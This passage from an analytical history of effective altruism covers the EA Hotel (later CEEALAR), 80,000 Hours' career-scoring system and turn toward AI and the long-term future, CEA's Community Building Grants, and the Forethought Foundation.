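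Colbourn compared this with giving people the money to live where they liked. A frugal person in London might manage on £15,000 a year, so the same donation would support someone in Blackpool for more than two and a half times as long. Residents would also save an hour or two a day on chores. He concluded that a Londoner would have to be about four times as productive as the average guest to be a better use of the money.

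If the hotel failed, he expected to lose about £20,000 on the sale of the building and up to £33,000 on six months' running costs, or roughly £50,000 in all, plus 250 hours of his own time. He thought the possible gain was far larger, even with a 50% chance of failure. Like an investor in start-ups, he expected many stays to produce little and one major success to make up for the rest. That argument is sound if such successes are likely enough, but it is very hard to refute, because a lack of major successes so far doesn't rule out one from a future guest.

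### Whom to let in

Colbourn kept the selection process light to spare people a detailed grant application. He thought he could do this because few people would want to live in Blackpool. Guests had to promise to work towards doing the most good they could, and to discuss their plans in a video call. He also intended to require approval from four of five trustees for any free stay of more than a month.

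Vollmer, soon to be an adviser to the LTFF, thought the hotel would attract the wrong projects. He argued that people with good ideas could usually get a grant and would do better work in London, Oxford or San Francisco, near others in their field. He expected the hotel to fill up with people whom other funders had refused, a few of whom might do real harm. He would rather pay $25,000 for work worth $100,000 than $4,000 for work worth $50,000. The first option leaves a surplus of $75,000 and the second $46,000, so he is right if there is only one person to support. But $25,000 would pay for six people at the lower price, and together they would produce work worth $300,000. The hotel therefore made sense for people who could not get funding to live in San Francisco.

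The first long-term resident was such a person. He was teaching himself machine learning, had never applied for a grant and doubted he would get one. He pointed out that EA Grants had accepted only 33 of 722 applications, and did not believe CEA could reliably pick the best 33. He also thought living among other effective altruists would help people notice the risks in their own projects. Another commenter added that the poor location and tiny allowance would limit the damage anyone could do.

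Colbourn took procrastination seriously because he had procrastinated through most of his doctorate. But he had also found LessWrong and the beginnings of a 3D-printing business that way, so he was reluctant to forbid it. He suggested a three-month trial period and a one-page progress report every quarter. A guest who did nothing would have to leave at the two-year limit, but would have cost £11,400 by then.

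He had a weaker answer to the danger of "ideological nepotism", which means rewarding people for having the right values and knowing the right jargon. He said that every community with shared beliefs does this to some extent, and that being aware of it should reduce it. But to protect against fraud, he proposed asking for a history of involvement in EA and references from respected members. That would make the favouritism worse, because an insider with a poor idea would find it easier to get a room than an outsider with a good one.

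### What residents produced, and who paid

By November 2019 the hotel had cost about £110,400 to run, of which residents had contributed £17,900, and people had spent a total of about 7,600 days there. That works out at £14.50 per person per day, or £5,300 a year, slightly below Colbourn's estimate. The hotel listed its results as two published papers, two jobs and two internships at EA organisations, three AI safety events and a series of posts on LessWrong and the Forum. Residents estimated that more than half of the value would not have existed without the hotel.

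This was a modest output for nearly 21 years of people's time, although a list of outputs leaves out whatever they learned. The residents' estimate is also weak evidence, since they were living there for little or nothing and the hotel was appealing for money, so the hotel's benefits are much less well established than its costs.

Donors were hard to convince. When the EA Hotel first appealed for funding, it was fully booked and had money until May 2019. By October 2019 it had almost run out, and it was spending about £5,700 a month. Colbourn still thought it was the best use of additional EA money, but said he would lose his financial independence if he supported it further. One Forum user, who could have paid for a whole year, asked how the hotel compared with fighting polio or helping animals, and found no clear answer. Others replied that promising new projects are always hard to measure.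 That is true, but someone choosing between charities still needs a reason to pick the hotel. According to the EA Hotel (2019), about £9,500 in new donations and £4,000 in late payments from residents kept it open until February 2020.

The hotel was not among the LTFF's April 2019 grantees, although the fund looked like an obvious source of support. In a comment on the recommendations, Habryka said he favoured paying the hotel's costs for a year. He liked the idea of a safety net for people who took risks, including by criticising powerful members of the movement. He also thought the hotel was more likely than most projects he had supported to do slight harm, because it might gather young, frustrated people in an isolated place. He also saw nobody ready to run it permanently. Vollmer wanted somewhat stricter vetting. Habryka replied that a high barrier would destroy the safety net, because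 critics of important people would no longer feel sure of getting a room.

The hotel had apparently not received that grant by November 2019, when its only donations besides Colbourn's were about £36,000 from more than 50 individuals. CEA had turned it down for an EA Grant too, but offered to help it find a manager. Larger funders came later, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn supports. The fund had given the hotel more than $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*.

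### The hotel as CEEALAR

The hotel became a registered charity on 3 June 2020, according to Open Charities' *Centre For Enabling Ea Learning & Research*. It usually shortens its registered name to CEEALAR. It has become more selective and more expensive. CEEALAR now puts the cost at under £1,100 per person per month. At that limit, a year costs £13,200, more than twice the original estimate, though part of the increase is inflation.

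The hotel hosted 66 people in 2025, about 20 at a time. When a Forum user asked for a success story, CEEALAR (2025) named ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety. The organisers of its British branch met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which had a grant to run 18 courses in 18 months. This is the best candidate so far for the single success that would justify the money spent on the rest. How much credit the hotel deserves depends on whether the organisers would have met and gone ahead anyway, and CEEALAR calls its influence only plausible.

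New managers took over the hotel in the summer of 2025. For 2026 they planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, alongside the usual open-ended stays. They did this partly because funders find a fellowship easier to assess than free housing for people who direct their own work. Several Forum users objected that other organisations already ran fellowships, and that the hotel was valuable because it let people work without constantly having to impress a funder.

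In November 2025 CEEALAR was short of money again. It had enough for about four months, wanted £270,000 for the following year, and urgently needed £30,000 to repair a 19th-century roof that was in danger of collapse. Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, shows $3,226 raised towards a goal of $150,000.

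## Steering careers and research toward the long-term future

80,000 Hours probably had more influence than any other organisation in the movement on which problems people chose to work on. A quarter of the people who got involved in EA in 2018 had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016. CEA used 80,000 Hours' list of recommended careers to judge local groups. William MacAskill started a foundation to pay academics who study whether the long-term future should come first.

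### What was new in 2018

80,000 Hours had turned toward the long-term future before 2018. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). In 2017 it drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, the careers it most wanted people to enter. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) also shows that it had replaced workshops with one-to-one advice, launched a podcast and a job board, and hired Niel Bowerman to specialise in AI policy.

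In 2018, 80,000 Hours concentrated on a smaller number of larger career changes. It wanted readers aged roughly 25 to 35 who could soon do research, management or policy work on one of its priority problems. Its review of the year listed these as AI, biological risks, research into global priorities, building effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions (80,000 Hours, 2019). It also published an article on which careers it thought best, which it considered probably its most important piece of the year because its views had not been clear before.

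| | By December 2017 | During 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 15 episodes | 34 more episodes; subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000 |
| Job board | About 10 jobs listed; no known job changes | More than 50 new jobs a month; several people found work through it |
| AI policy | Specialist adviser hired | 46 people advised; careers article drafted |
| China specialists | On the list of priority paths | Careers article published |
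| Career guide | Main introduction to the advice | Replacement half drafted |

The podcast did the most to change how people used 80,000 Hours. Many episodes lasted two or three hours, and people who started one listened to more than half of it on average. The website had about 1.6 million visitors, as in 2017, but the total time people spent on its material rose by 60%. The job board also did better than expected. 80,000 Hours had not planned to invest more in it, but people then found jobs through it at DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and an Oxford centre for AI governance.

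AI policy was harder to write about, because people in the field disagreed about how to present it in public. Bowerman surveyed 134 people about what kept them from entering the field. The most common obstacle was a lack of information about specific options, followed by a lack of qualifications and funding.

80,000 Hours had decided that its career guide was too basic for the readers it now wanted. The guide opened with job satisfaction and giving away 10% of one's income, and 80,000 Hours thought it should probably begin with how to choose a problem, the risk of extinction or longtermism. It began writing a series on its "key ideas" to replace the guide. It did not realise until the autumn that a summary, together with articles it already had, could have replaced the guide at once. In an appendix to the review, 80,000 Hours (2019) called the delay a mistake that might have lost it hundreds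 of promising applicants.

The old guide was also out of date. It told readers to build "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would help them later, and some took this as a reason to go into consulting. By December 2017, 80,000 Hours thought that most people who shared its priorities should enter a priority path directly or go to graduate school. It planned to publish a correction in January 2018, but a year later the old article still misrepresented its views.

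### How 80,000 Hours scored a career change

80,000 Hours measured its success in plan changes. It counted one when someone reported changing their career plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then gave the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how much good they expected from it and how likely it was to have happened anyway.

A 100-point change was typically a move into a promising job in a priority path, such as research on AI strategy at OpenAI. A 10-point change was often a step that gave someone roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching such a job, such as starting a graduate degree with AI safety in mind. About a quarter of the 1-point changes were pledges to give away a tenth of one's income.

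| Points per change | Changes recorded in 2018 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 487 |
| 10 | 38 | 380 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total before corrections | 535 | 1,867 |

Ten people therefore accounted for 54% of the points. 80,000 Hours reported a lower total, 1,713, mainly because an upgrade adds only the difference between the old and new scores. Someone who rises from 10 points to 100 appears in the table as a 100-point change but adds only 90 to the year's total. 80,000 Hours also downgraded seven older 10-point changes and recorded four cases in which it had made someone's career slightly worse. If eight of the ten people had already held 10 points, and the seven downgraded changes lost all of theirs, the deductions would be 80, 70 and 4 points, which gives exactly 1,713. 80,000 Hours did not publish this breakdown, so other combinations are possible.

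80,000 Hours fell 487 points short of its 2018 target of 2,200. It had recorded 2,211 points in 2017, but much of that came from the only 1,000-point career change in its history. Without that change, the total would have grown by about 30% in 2018. 80,000 Hours valued the change at $20 million in donations, with a plausible range of $700,000 to $60 million, and thought it would have estimated $3 million a year earlier. Because the total depends so heavily on one such guess, it is a poor measure of whether a year went well.

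The choice of weights matters almost as much. 80,000 Hours had come to think that a 100-point change should count for about 150 points and a 1-point change for 0.7. With those weights, it missed its target by 3% instead of 22%.

The number of 10-point changes recorded by 80,000 Hours fell from 50 to 38. The organisation thought stricter scoring might explain much of the drop, and it had also been without one of its advisers for more than six months. It recorded fewer 1-point changes partly because its website no longer prominently asked readers to fill in its survey, and responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

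The ten large changes are also weak evidence about the new strategy, because people took 1.2 years on average to go from receiving advice to a 100-point rating, so most of the ten reflected earlier work. The specialist advice on AI policy was even harder to judge. It produced about 0.3 points per hour, the same as ordinary advice in 2018. With the revised weights, the figures were 0.7 for specialist advice and 0.4 for ordinary advice, but with only 46 people advised, one person's success could account for the difference.

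### Who deserves the credit

80,000 Hours described a Harvard law student who was already interested in effective altruism and had considered corporate, environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer at the Future of Humanity Institute. The student estimated a less than 5% chance of being on that path without 80,000 Hours, though 80,000 Hours itself thought that figure was too low. Another lawyer estimated that its advice had brought him into the field two years sooner, so it could reasonably claim credit for two years of his work rather than his whole career.

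Credit for a career change is hard to divide because several groups often help the same person. Suppose a change is worth 50 points, and one group spends 49 hours helping the person while another spends one. If the change needed both groups, each can truthfully claim all 50 points, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any. 80,000 Hours gave an example like this and admitted that it had found no better system. The problem arose in practice because people who made 10-point changes had most often heard of 80,000 Hours through the EA community, so a local group, a conference and an adviser could all count the same person.

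80,000 Hours put its past costs at $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time for every 100 points. Donors and researchers it asked said that bringing someone into such a job a few years early was typically worth $1 million to $3 million in donations. Even if their figures were ten times too high, the value would exceed the money spent. But 80,000 Hours had valued a year of its staff's time at $528,000 in 2017, so 0.45 years would be worth about $238,000, and including that cost would remove most of the surplus. It later withdrew the estimate as unreliable, without finding a better one.

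The scores also leave out most people whom the advice harmed or put off, because they had little reason to report back. 80,000 Hours said it would be surprised if there were enough of them to cancel much of the good it did, but its records could not confirm or rule this out.

### Did it narrow the movement to AI?

Some effective altruists complained that 80,000 Hours had reduced a movement with many causes to recruitment for AI safety. The organization replied that only two of the nine priority paths in its new introduction dealt directly with AI safety, and that it recommended many other options. In 2018 it had also raised its standard for people entering technical AI research, so fewer of that year's plan changes were in that field.

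80,000 Hours recommended careers as different as operations, China expertise and global priorities research, all largely for the sake of the long-term future. All of its 100-point changes, and most of its 10-point ones, concerned global catastrophic risks or movement building. This was partly because the scoring compared careers with donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. Someone who thought poverty was more urgent would have scored the same careers differently.

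In 2017, 80,000 Hours listed among its achievements that it had helped turn the attention of the movement's members toward the long-term future and animal welfare, and had made AI a common career choice. By 2018 it had narrowed its advice to the long-term future, though the complaint that it cared only about AI was exaggerated. It suggested that other groups should advise people who wanted to work on global health or factory farming.

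Since April 2025 the complaint has been much more accurate. 80,000 Hours now focuses its new work on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It has kept its older articles online and still lists some jobs unrelated to AI, but it does little or no research into those careers. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected, and pointed readers to newer organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It also went ahead with publishing its career guide as a book, although in 2018 it had planned to retire the guide.

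The decision rested on a forecast that 80,000 Hours has since softened. In the version posted on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours (2025) wrote that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above one half. The case for urgency still holds, but people starting long training now have a somewhat better chance of finishing in time.

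### Too many people for too few jobs

Another criticism was that 80,000 Hours encouraged a large audience to pursue very few jobs. It had 210,000 newsletter subscribers, while fields such as AI safety and global priorities research had fewer than 100 people working full-time. In 2018, 3,800 people joined the waiting list for its one-to-one advice and 217 received it. It had already warned in December 2017 that it might push people toward overly competitive careers and leave them burnt out or disillusioned.

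In early 2018 some leading researchers told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer to technical AI safety should be good enough for one of the world's top three PhD programmes in machine learning. Its own guidance set the bar at the top ten, and it was unsure which standard was right. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already following an easier standard. 80,000 Hours said a degree in machine learning would still prepare them for AI policy, engineering or a well-paid job that let them donate more.

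It also said that people who answered its surveys, even when it asked for criticism, overwhelmingly found its material motivating. But people who had given up were less likely to answer. A better reply was that some priority paths were less competitive than readers assumed, and that a significant fraction of graduates could get a useful government job. It promised to be clearer about whom its advice was for, but decided to keep its narrow focus for the next few years.

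The criticism seems largely right, and the scoring helps explain why the problem was easy to overlook. If a 10-point change means a one-in-ten chance of a 100-point job, ten such changes are worth 100 points, even though nine of the ten people will probably not get the job. That is a fair way to estimate the benefit to the world, but it leaves out the years those nine may spend preparing for a job they never get.

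### Community Building Grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) applied the same priorities to local groups. In February 2018 it announced grants of $5,000 to $100,000, mainly so that volunteers could become paid organisers. A full-time organiser would normally get $35,000 to live on and $10,000 for the group's expenses. CEA looked for organisers it would be excited to "replicate" ten or a hundred times, and cared more about how well a group's core members understood effective altruism than about meeting attendance.

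By the autumn, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) had made 22 offers totalling $623,000, an average of about $28,000 each. Eighteen were to pay people to work on their groups, and four were for projects or general expenses. The Centre spent much more than it had expected because the applicants were better than it had hoped and it had become less worried about indirect harm.

It judged the grants mainly by members' careers. In a group's first year, it counted members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. In later years it would count those who went on to work in these areas. It based its list of suitable roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths but made it somewhat broader. A member who became a GiveWell donor or an excellent teacher might do a lot of good, but would not count toward the main measure.

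CEA foresaw several ways this could distort a group's work. Organisers might press members to apply for jobs that did not suit them, or steer them toward the field where they were most likely to get an interview, rather than the one where they could do the most good. They might recruit too widely, or neglect honest discussion and helping other groups. They might also come to believe that career changes mattered most, and stop questioning the measure.

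To limit this, CEA said it would give credit afterwards for other good results and would renew grants only for organisers who represented the movement well. These safeguards were sensible but relied on CEA's judgement, whereas an organiser could count interviews. The interview measure also made the shortage of jobs worse. Five members who were interviewed for the same internship counted as five successes, even if only one could get it. CEA hoped that local groups would eventually send more than 100 people a year into high-priority positions.

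In October 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) renewed its support for groups in Cambridge, Oxford, Geneva, Sweden and the Czech Republic. It also became more selective and expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants by the end of the year. *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) explains that some grants had achieved far more than others, that CEA had raised less money than expected, and that it wanted to leave decisions to its next chief executive. In 2021 CEA limited the programme to certain universities, cities and countries, and the EA Infrastructure Fund began to consider organisers elsewhere.

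The programme still pays established city and national groups, but it accepts no new applicants. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026) announced that EA Funds would take over evaluating grants, and that CEA would end its regular calls with organisers and its retreats in their existing form. CEA had tried to write a standard plan that any group could follow, but the best groups worked in different ways and depended heavily on their leaders. CEA expected some organisers to miss the support, and thought good ones might become harder to recruit and keep.

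### The Forethought Foundation

80,000 Hours and CEA both acted on the view that the long-term future deserved priority, which few academics had examined. The Global Priorities Institute began studying it at Oxford University in 2018, with researchers in philosophy, economics and, later, psychology. Hilary Greaves, its founding director, built up a community of academics in the field, as Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

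MacAskill announced the Forethought Foundation on 4 December 2018 to support such research outside Oxford. It also offered to look after the institute's visitors and save its staff time. The Forethought Foundation (2018) invited master's and doctoral students in philosophy and economics to apply for fellowships worth £5,000 a year, roughly the cost of a year's stay at the EA Hotel. Fellows could attend an annual event in Oxford and apply for full funding for their degrees.

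The foundation had raised £450,000 (30%) of the £1.5 million it wanted for its first two years. It budgeted £300,000 for staff and between £650,000 and £1 million for fellowships and other programmes. It planned to become an independent charity in 2019, although the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* page describes it as part of CEA.

The foundation offered to fund research that "defends or criticises" the idea that the long-term effects of our actions should be our main concern. This was sensible because CEA and 80,000 Hours were already directing money and careers based on that idea, and a good objection could have saved them from a large mistake. The foundation still wasn't neutral, since it chose the topic, and students who thought the question misguided were less likely to apply than those who found it exciting. But critics who did apply could expect money and an audience that took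 their arguments seriously.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where several of 80,000 Hours' advisees had found work, on 16 April 2024. The Oxford Times (2024) reported that the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the philosophy faculty. The Forethought Foundation also closed in 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025 after seven years. The latter's *History of GPI* says its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals during that time. MacAskill has since co-founded Forethought Research, which is separate from the Forethought Foundation.
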